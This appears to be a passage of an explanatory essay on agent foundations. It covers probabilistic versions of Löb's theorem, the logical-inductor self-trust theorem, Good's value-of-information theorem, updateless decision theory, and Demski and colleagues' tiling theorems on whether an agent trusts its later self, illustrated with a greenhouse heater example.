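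Stuart Armstrong examined in 2013 whether such a reasoner would face something like the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem concerns a theory T that proves "if T proves φ, then φ". To get a probabilistic version, we can replace "T proves φ" with "P(φ) is at least 0.9". The new theorem would be that if T proves "if P(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ", then T proves φ. Armstrong found a simple counterexample, which assumes that T can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1:

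1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false. So T also proves that P("0 = 1") is close to 0, and in particular below 0.9.
2. An "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So T proves "if P('0 = 1') is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1".
3. If the probabilistic version were correct, T would have to prove 0 = 1, which a consistent theory doesn't.

So the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. The original proof breaks down because of the same small margin that avoids the paradox. Its self-referential sentence becomes a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then φ". But a reasoner with a credence of exactly 0.9 in L can be nearly certain only that this credence is above 0.8999, or some other number below 0.9. The argument therefore derives φ only from a credence in L slightly above 0.9, whereas proving L requires deriving φ from any credence of at least 0.9.

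Unlike the proof-based agent, this reasoner can be certain that it doesn't give a high credence to 0 = 1. That removes one barrier to self-trust, but it neither shows that a high later credence is a good sign of truth nor provides an agent that can compute its credences.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

A program can compute a logical inductor's credences, which are prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. The program updates them each day while another process slowly lists theorems.

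A logical inductor's trust in a theory's proofs differs from the proof-based agent's. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's credence on day n that a consistent theory has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases, even if the inductor could never check that many proofs. Its credence that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction stays strictly between 0 and 1. But they point out that trusting a theory is different from trusting one's own credences.

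For its own credences, the inductor satisfies a version of the averaging rule in the digit example. Its price for a sentence on day n comes ever closer to the price it expects on a chosen later day. Garrabrant and colleagues call a stronger result the self-trust theorem. Let m be the later day, and write P_m(φ) for that day's price for φ. The theorem is

E_n[ 1(φ) × Ind(P_m(φ) > p) ] ≳ p × E_n[ Ind(P_m(φ) > p) ].

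Here is what the symbols mean:

- φ is the sentence for day n, from a list that an efficient program can write out. The limit p and the later day m can also depend on n.
- E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, the average it would calculate from that day's prices.
- 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind is a blurred yes-or-no answer to whether the later price is above p. It is 0 up to p, rises steadily over a short interval above p, and is 1 from there on.
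- ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but by an amount that shrinks to nothing as n increases.

If we divide both sides by the expectation on the right, we get roughly

P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

The division is safe only if that expectation doesn't approach zero. A logical inductor may have a price of 0.1 today for a claim about a digit, but its credence in the claim, conditional on the later price being above 0.95, will eventually be at least about 0.95.

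A trader can profit from an inductor that violates this. Suppose the inductor charges 60 cents for a ticket on φ that is refunded unless the later price of φ exceeds 0.95. The trader buys one today and, if the later price exceeds 0.95, sells an ordinary ticket on φ at that price. The payouts on the two tickets cancel out, so the trader makes at least 35 cents whether or not φ is true. If this opportunity kept coming up, the trader's profits would grow without limit, and the prices wouldn't be those of a logical inductor. The trade is close to van Fraassen's, but it requires a pattern of violations that an efficient program can keep exploiting, rather than the single violation his bookmaker needs.

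### Why the condition has to be blurred

Suppose p is 0.95 and the blur is 0.01 wide. A later price of 0.95 then gets no weight, 0.955 gets half weight, and 0.96 gets full weight. The blur can narrow from day to day.

Traders have to follow the same pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only strategies in which the amounts traded change continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no prices that kept the traders from profiting. For example, a trader can't jump from selling nothing at a price of 0.95 to selling a full ticket at a slightly higher price.

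The theorem would also be false with a sharp condition. For example, φ could be the sentence "the price of φ on day m will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor rightly gives φ a credence near 0 instead of trusting its later price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for such a sentence on the day in question approaches 0.5. If the number in the sentence is 0.8 instead, the price approaches 0.8. The price gets so close that, to any efficient trader, it looks 80% likely to be just below 0.8 and 20% likely to be at or above it. If it looked more than 80% likely to be below, traders would buy the ticket and push up the price.

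So when the number is 0.5, the later price might be 0.5000001. A sharp condition would count this as fully above 0.5, even though φ is then certainly false. With a blur of 0.01, this price gets a weight of only 0.00001, so the case hardly matters. The inductor's credence in φ is very low given that the later price is exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given that the price is extremely close to 0.5. Likewise, the agent in the greenhouse could trust its midnight credence to within a small margin even though it couldn't predict whether the heater would come on.

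### A high-level fact about later thinking

"The later price will be above 0.95" is a high-level fact about a long computation. Many different sets of prices would make it true, and many arguments could produce those prices. The inductor relies on a general connection between its later prices and the truth, as the chess player relies on a connection between the engine's choice and the winning move. It can do this without first determining which calculations it will make before day m, what the exact price will be, or whether φ is true.

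The drug and forgotten-dinner problems don't arise for the inductor, because its later prices are by definition the output of the same program, which keeps every theorem on its list. The theorem doesn't cover a machine whose memory somebody has altered, so a real agent would need evidence that its later credences will come from the process it trusts.

The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the number of days grows without limit. For any given list of sentences, the shortfall eventually drops below one percentage point and stays there, but the theorem doesn't give a date. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and that their algorithm is impractical. We could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee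 to an agent that must decide today whether to trust tomorrow's credence in one particular sentence.

The greenhouse agent would need more than a perfectly reliable credence to hand over control. The self-trust theorem concerns prices, and an inductor doesn't choose actions or even decide which questions to think about. This afternoon's agent could know that by midnight it will have an accurate credence about whether each heater setting would keep the plants alive, and still not know that the midnight agent will pick a setting that does.

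## Can an agent trust its later choices without knowing what they will be?

Suppose the greenhouse agent can set the heater at six o'clock, or wait for a free and perfectly reliable frost forecast at midnight and set it then. At six, the agent's credence in frost is 0.3. Running the heater keeps the plants alive in any weather but burns fuel, so the agent values it at 0.8. Leaving it off is worth 1 without frost and 0 with frost.

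| | Frost | No frost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heater on now | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Leave it off now | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wait, then choose the better setting | 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 |

The agent should wait. At six o'clock it doesn't know whether the heater will be on tonight, but it trusts itself to pick the better setting at midnight.

### What Good's theorem assumes about the later chooser

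Good's 1967 theorem about free information generalises this example. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. The agent will learn exactly one of several possible results E. Its expected utility for an action is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by its credences. The two plans are then worth

- deciding now: the highest value, over actions a, of the sum of P(E) × EU(a given E)
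- learning first: the sum of P(E) × (the highest value of EU(a given E)).

Learning first is never worth less than acting now. The agent could still take the action that now looks best, whatever the result, and switching to the best action for each result can't lower the average value. Learning first is worth more unless one action is best whatever the agent learns. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

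The proof assumes the agent knows it will choose the best action by its updated credences. Suppose the greenhouse agent will instead pick the worse setting with probability q after hearing the forecast. Waiting is then worth 0.94 − 0.38q, so if q is above about 37%, the agent should set the heater now without waiting for the forecast. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain information, such as a half-heard forecast, but still requires the agent to choose well afterwards.

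Information must also leave the value of each action unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel only if she didn't know who the villain was. She has good reason to refuse a free plot summary. In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put a dollar in that box. If the person simply chooses, she can expect the dollar. If she first reads a note that she is 90% sure identifies the right box, she will follow the note and can expect only 90 cents. (This assumes that she judges actions by what they would cause.)

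The theorem is also hard for a bounded agent to apply. We got the figure of 0.94 by working out the best setting for each forecast, which meant making the midnight decision in advance for every possible case. An agent waiting because that decision takes six more hours to compute can't do this, so it needs some other reason to expect a good choice.

### Choosing by the prior

An agent may also want to change what its later self will do even when it expects that self to reason perfectly. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that has updated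 on the result will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would rewrite its own program to make itself pay, so its way of making decisions doesn't tile.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent evaluates every action by its prior, the credences it had before it observed anything. When the coin lands heads, the agent pays, because paying is the best response to heads according to its prior. In ordinary cases, the agent acts as if it had updated. For example, the best response to a frost forecast is to turn on the heater, whether the agent works this out before or after hearing the forecast. According to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the theory works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, but in some senses an updateless agent does not learn.

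### A whole policy or one action at a time

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport prove several tiling theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches, for updateless agents. They say that an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify the later agent, it doesn't prefer to. Each agent has a policy, a table that gives an action for every possible observation. A self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. Every such action has a harmless lookalike, such as a robot only pretending to alter its circuits with a soldering iron.

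One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the entire table at once, picking the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Tiling is then easy to prove if the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification can be converted into one that doesn't by replacing each modifying action with its lookalike and writing into the table the entries the modification would have forced. The new policy produces the same behaviour and so has the same value, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer the modification.

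This agent doesn't need to trust its later choices, because it has already settled them all. If it repeats the calculation at midnight, it gets the same answer it got at six. Demski and his co-authors therefore find the theorem unsatisfying and point out that powerful agents can't realistically make all their decisions in one computation. If our greenhouse agent might see any of 100 temperature readings and has two heater settings, it has 2^100 policies to compare, or about 10^30. If it took the readings one at a time, it would have only 200 pairs of reading and setting to consider.

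Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, does take them one at a time. On observing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest

E(u given that I do a on observing o),

where u is utility and E is the expectation according to the prior. The agent is uncertain about its other choices, so it now has something to trust, but it may also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it has a credence of 0.8 that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. On the first attempt, it would be better off rewiring itself to press green both times.

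A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule out such traps. The simplest way is to assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered separately. The agent's own policy with the self-modification removed is equally good overall, so its actions look at least as good, and the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself. But this argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Demski and his co-authors call bold and unjustifiable because it amounts to the agent simply believing that its own decisions are good.

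### The third theorem, line by line

Their third theorem lets the agent reason about how it will choose. Suppose the greenhouse agent can open or close the vents at six o'clock and may see a reading of 2 degrees at midnight. At six, it could also solder the heater's switch, which would force the heater to come on at that reading.

Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a at six, and let W(a, b) be the expected utility of doing a at six and b at a midnight reading of 2 degrees. Call soldering m, its lookalike m′, and the midnight action that it forces f. The "best pair" is the a and b with the highest W(a, b), where a must not be self-modifying. The theorem makes five assumptions:

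- Limited self-modification: soldering fixes exactly one response to a different observation, and the forced response does not itself modify the agent.
- Fine-grained fairness: V(m) = W(m′, f). Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then doing f anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: "argmax" means the option with the highest value. If the agent supposes only that its midnight action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair, it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
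- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the midnight action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that its midnight action will be whichever one looks best by itself.

The proof is a chain that starts with the value of soldering. Each line is at least as large as the one above it, and in every line *a* ranges only over actions that don't modify the agent.

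| Line | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) | The value of soldering |
| 2 | = W(m′, f) | Fine-grained fairness |
| 3 | ≤ the highest W(a, f) | m′ is one of the available a's |
| 4 | ≤ the highest W(a, b) | f is one of the available b's |
| 5 | ≤ the highest value of a, given "at midnight I do whatever belongs to the best pair" | Faith in joint argmax |
| 6 | = the highest value of a, given "at midnight I do whatever looks best by itself" | Action coordination |
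| 7 | = the highest V(a) | The agent is already certain of the condition in line 6, so dropping it changes nothing |

Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent's program alone.

Up to line 4, the midnight action is a specific one, such as turning the heater on, but from line 5 onwards the agent knows it only as whatever action maximises a certain expectation. The proof-based agent got stuck at a similar point, when it had to conclude that a statement was true because a proof of it existed. Here the agent has to get from the value of the best action to the value of choosing by a rule that aims at the best action, and faith in joint argmax permits this step.

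### How much faith does the argmax need?

This assumption can fail in a simple case. Suppose that at a reading of 2 degrees, turning the heater on is worth 1 and leaving it off is worth 0, whatever the agent did with the vents. Suppose also that the agent expects errors in its midnight calculation to make it choose the wrong setting one time in ten. The best pair is worth 1, but "whatever I choose at midnight" is worth only 0.9, so the assumption fails by 0.1. The theorem's conclusion fails too, because the agent will solder the switch, which is worth 1, rather than leave it alone, which is worth 0.9.

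The shortfall depends on how much worse the wrong setting is. If the wrong setting were worth 0.99, a one in ten chance of choosing it would leave a shortfall of 0.001.

Demski and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption is strong. The agent doesn't have to know which action it will take, but it must either know exactly how good that action will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

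For an agent with coherent credences, the assumption seems to be a full violation rather than almost one. The agent's expectation for "whatever I choose" is the average value of its possible choices, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This average equals the highest value only if all the weight is on options with that value. So if turning the heater on is the single best action at midnight, the agent can satisfy the assumption only if it is already certain that it will turn the heater on. It can remain unsure only between actions that tie for best.

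A bounded agent's credences need not be consistent with one another. The observer of Deep Blue had good reason to expect it to win, although her guesses about its individual moves implied otherwise. An agent might likewise expect close to 1 from "whatever I choose" while still giving some credence to the wrong setting. But the higher expectation would need a justification, such as a good record of midnight choices, and the theorem doesn't include one.

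An earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, ran into a related difficulty. Its proof relies on an inequality expressing that the agent's choice is the best one. The proof also needs a well-defined expectation conditional on each action, which standard probability doesn't provide for an action the agent is certain not to take. The agent therefore has to leave some chance of taking an action it thinks is worse. Learning agents often do this through "exploration steps", in which they occasionally try such an action, but these steps can make the inequality false and so undermine the proof.

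The difficulty would disappear if the agent could look up its midnight choice in advance. Researchers at MIRI have studied hypothetical machines with "reflective oracles", which give a computation access to the output of any computation, including itself. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains that tiling results for such machines would not solve the problem, because it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can predict. He also writes that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and expected utility is a better way to think about agents.

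The third theorem doesn't cover a more favourable case. Suppose that at six the agent has no idea which setting is right, so soldering the switch in either position is worth 0.5 by its present credences. By midnight it will have done six more hours of computation and will be right nine times in ten, so leaving the choice open is worth 0.9. The later self will make some mistakes, but the agent still has an excellent reason to trust it, as in Good's theorem. In the third theorem, however, the midnight action maximises an expectation based on the same prior that the agent uses at six. The extra thinking doesn't affect that expectation, so the theorem leaves out the main reason a bounded agent would have for deferring to its later self.

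### Treating a change of mind as an observation

Demski and his co-authors hope to bring thinking into the theory through logical inductors, whose credences improve as they compute. (They prefer the term "computational uncertainty" to "logical uncertainty".) An updateless agent is supposed to follow its prior, but a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything, so an agent built on one would be following arbitrary guesses.

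They illustrate the behavior they want instead with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 estimates the bias from them and agrees to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and pays, because on average the coin is fair. An updateless agent therefore uses new information unless its prior gives it a reason not to. If it could use the results of its own thinking in the same way, a poor prior would do less damage.

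A policy maps observations to actions, so an agent that has only been thinking needs something to count as an observation. The natural candidate is its complete list of credences, which would make a policy a table that assigns an action to each possible list. But on any day a logical inductor assigns credences to only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states all of tomorrow's credences is far longer than any sentence it considers today, so it has no meaningful credence in that sentence yet.

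Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, fills this gap. Appendix B of *Understanding Trust* describes it. Call a sentence small if the inductor really prices it today, and large otherwise. The small sentences keep their prices, apart from some rounding, so the result is still a logical inductor. The prices of large sentences have to obey extra rules. If Q is a possible list of tomorrow's prices, and Q(A) is the price it gives to A, two of the rules are

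- P_today(A given that tomorrow's list is Q) = Q(A)
- P_today(A) = the sum, over all possible lists Q, of P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(A).

These are the reflection principle and the averaging rule from our discussion of later beliefs, applied to a whole list of prices at once. When an agent changes its mind by thinking, the change now looks like ordinary conditioning on the statement "the list is Q".

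An inductor could easily satisfy the rules in a useless way, by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The averaging rule would hold, but the inductor would have given no credence to any price change that actually occurred. Researchers therefore need further rules to connect the large sentences with what the small ones already express about future prices.

An updateless agent also has to know how good each action would be if the agent had a given list of prices. Demski and his co-authors suggest requiring that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values. They also discuss Martín Soto's idea that a reasoner who believes a general claim should believe its instances, however long they are. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would give a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved one. Demski and Soto's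 earlier attempt at a logically uncertain updateless theory didn't produce a tiling theorem either. *Seeking Collaborators* does mention a limited tiling result for a different decision theory based on logical induction.

Even a complete version of Bayesian logical induction wouldn't by itself justify faith in joint argmax. It would let the agent reason sensibly about what its midnight credences might be, but the agent would still need grounds for expecting the action with the highest estimate at midnight to turn out well.

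### Learning to trust a choice by repeating it

An agent can get such grounds by making the same kind of choice many times. In their 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses that recommend options and promise specific rewards for them.

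The theory sets two requirements for the agent. Its average reward must not keep falling short of its estimates, and it must not keep dismissing a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, unless tests have shown that the prediction is too high. Suppose one hypothesis recommends turning the heater on at 2 degrees and predicts a reward of at least 0.95. If turning it on earns 1 every time, no test will discredit the hypothesis, so the agent's estimates must eventually rise to at least 0.95. Its average reward has to keep up with those estimates, so the agent must nearly always turn on the heater. It doesn't need to know in advance which setting is best or how good its choices are.

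*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed draft written some time after September 2025, applies this idea to the third theorem. The draft first replaces faith in joint argmax with a weaker assumption that allows a shortfall of some amount ε, which is 0.1 in our test case. The same reasoning then shows that soldering is worth at most ε more than leaving the program alone. The later lines of the proof don't increase this error, but if the agent is also unsure about action coordination or its own decision procedure, each adds a separate error.

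The draft then argues that a bounded inductive agent's average shortfall goes to zero. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong heater setting only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 10 mistakes in the first 100 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so its average shortfall falls from 0.1 to 0.001, although the mistakes never stop. Like the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, this is only a long-run guarantee.

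Several structural assumptions remain in the draft's main theorem:

- A self-modifying action still changes only one entry in the policy, and it is still worth the same as its lookalike combined with the forced action.
- The agent's choice in one situation gives no information about its choice in the other.
- One action at six o'clock is best whatever the agent does at midnight.
- The action with the highest true value at six o'clock is not a self-modifying one.

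The draft gives an example of why the choices have to be independent. Suppose the agent can do X or Y at six. With one midnight action, X is worth 0.9 and Y is worth 0.8. With a second midnight action, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.1. If X always occurs with the second midnight action and Y with the first, the agent will find that X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8, so it will prefer Y, even though X is better whichever midnight action it takes.

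The last assumption on the list is the most troubling. A tiling theorem is supposed to show that the agent has no reason to prefer self-modification, and this assumption comes close to stating that about the true values. The theorem adds that the agent's estimates will come to agree with those values on average. The draft concludes that it completely removes the need for omniscience in environments where choices are independent, but this conclusion seems too strong given how much the draft assumes.

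The draft offers two ways to drop the independence assumption. The agent can limit itself to situations in which the action it actually takes at six is best whatever happens at midnight. It may then miss the best outcome overall, and this approach still requires the assumption that the best action isn't a self-modifying one. Or the agent can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so that it learns what each pair is worth. It never has to solder, because pretending to solder and then doing the forced action is worth the same as soldering.

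This second route removes the assumptions about which actions are best, and it deals with the conflict over exploration by making deliberate mistakes too rare to affect the average. It doesn't work for a decision the agent will make only once, and it requires the average reward for each pair to stay the same from round to round. In the greenhouse, the agent would have to leave the heater off on freezing nights infinitely often, and somebody would have to replace the plants each time. If a choice could do permanent damage, the agent couldn't safely learn its value by trying it.

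### When should one inductor trust another?

Demski has since moved away from updateless agents. *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of the research he supervises in its training programme for AI safety researchers, says that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He wants to model trust between reasoners that update in the usual way, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. He asks, "When should one inductor trust another?"

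The self-trust theorem concerns the present and future prices of a single market, so it doesn't show whether one inductor should trust another. If traders in the first inductor's market could see the second's prices, they could bet in line with those prices on any subject where the second had done better, and the first should come to defer to it there. But this depends on a record of settled questions. The two could still disagree for a long time about questions that produce no such record, which may include some of those on which a person would most like advice.

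Trusting another agent's choices requires more than trusting its credences. In the third theorem, the six o'clock and midnight agents share a utility function and a prior, so the action that looks best at midnight is also best by the six o'clock agent's standards. A separate agent might have a different utility function and let the plants die even if it predicted frost perfectly.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* lists a similar problem among its open questions. The draft's argument values every action by a single set of prices. It no longer applies if a successor has its own inductor, because the two agents then have separate sets of prices. The draft suggests that the earlier agent might not need to forecast the successor's actions, and could instead specify which comparisons between actions the successor has to learn to get right and have the successor commit to doing so. The draft does not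 work out how the earlier agent would check that commitment.
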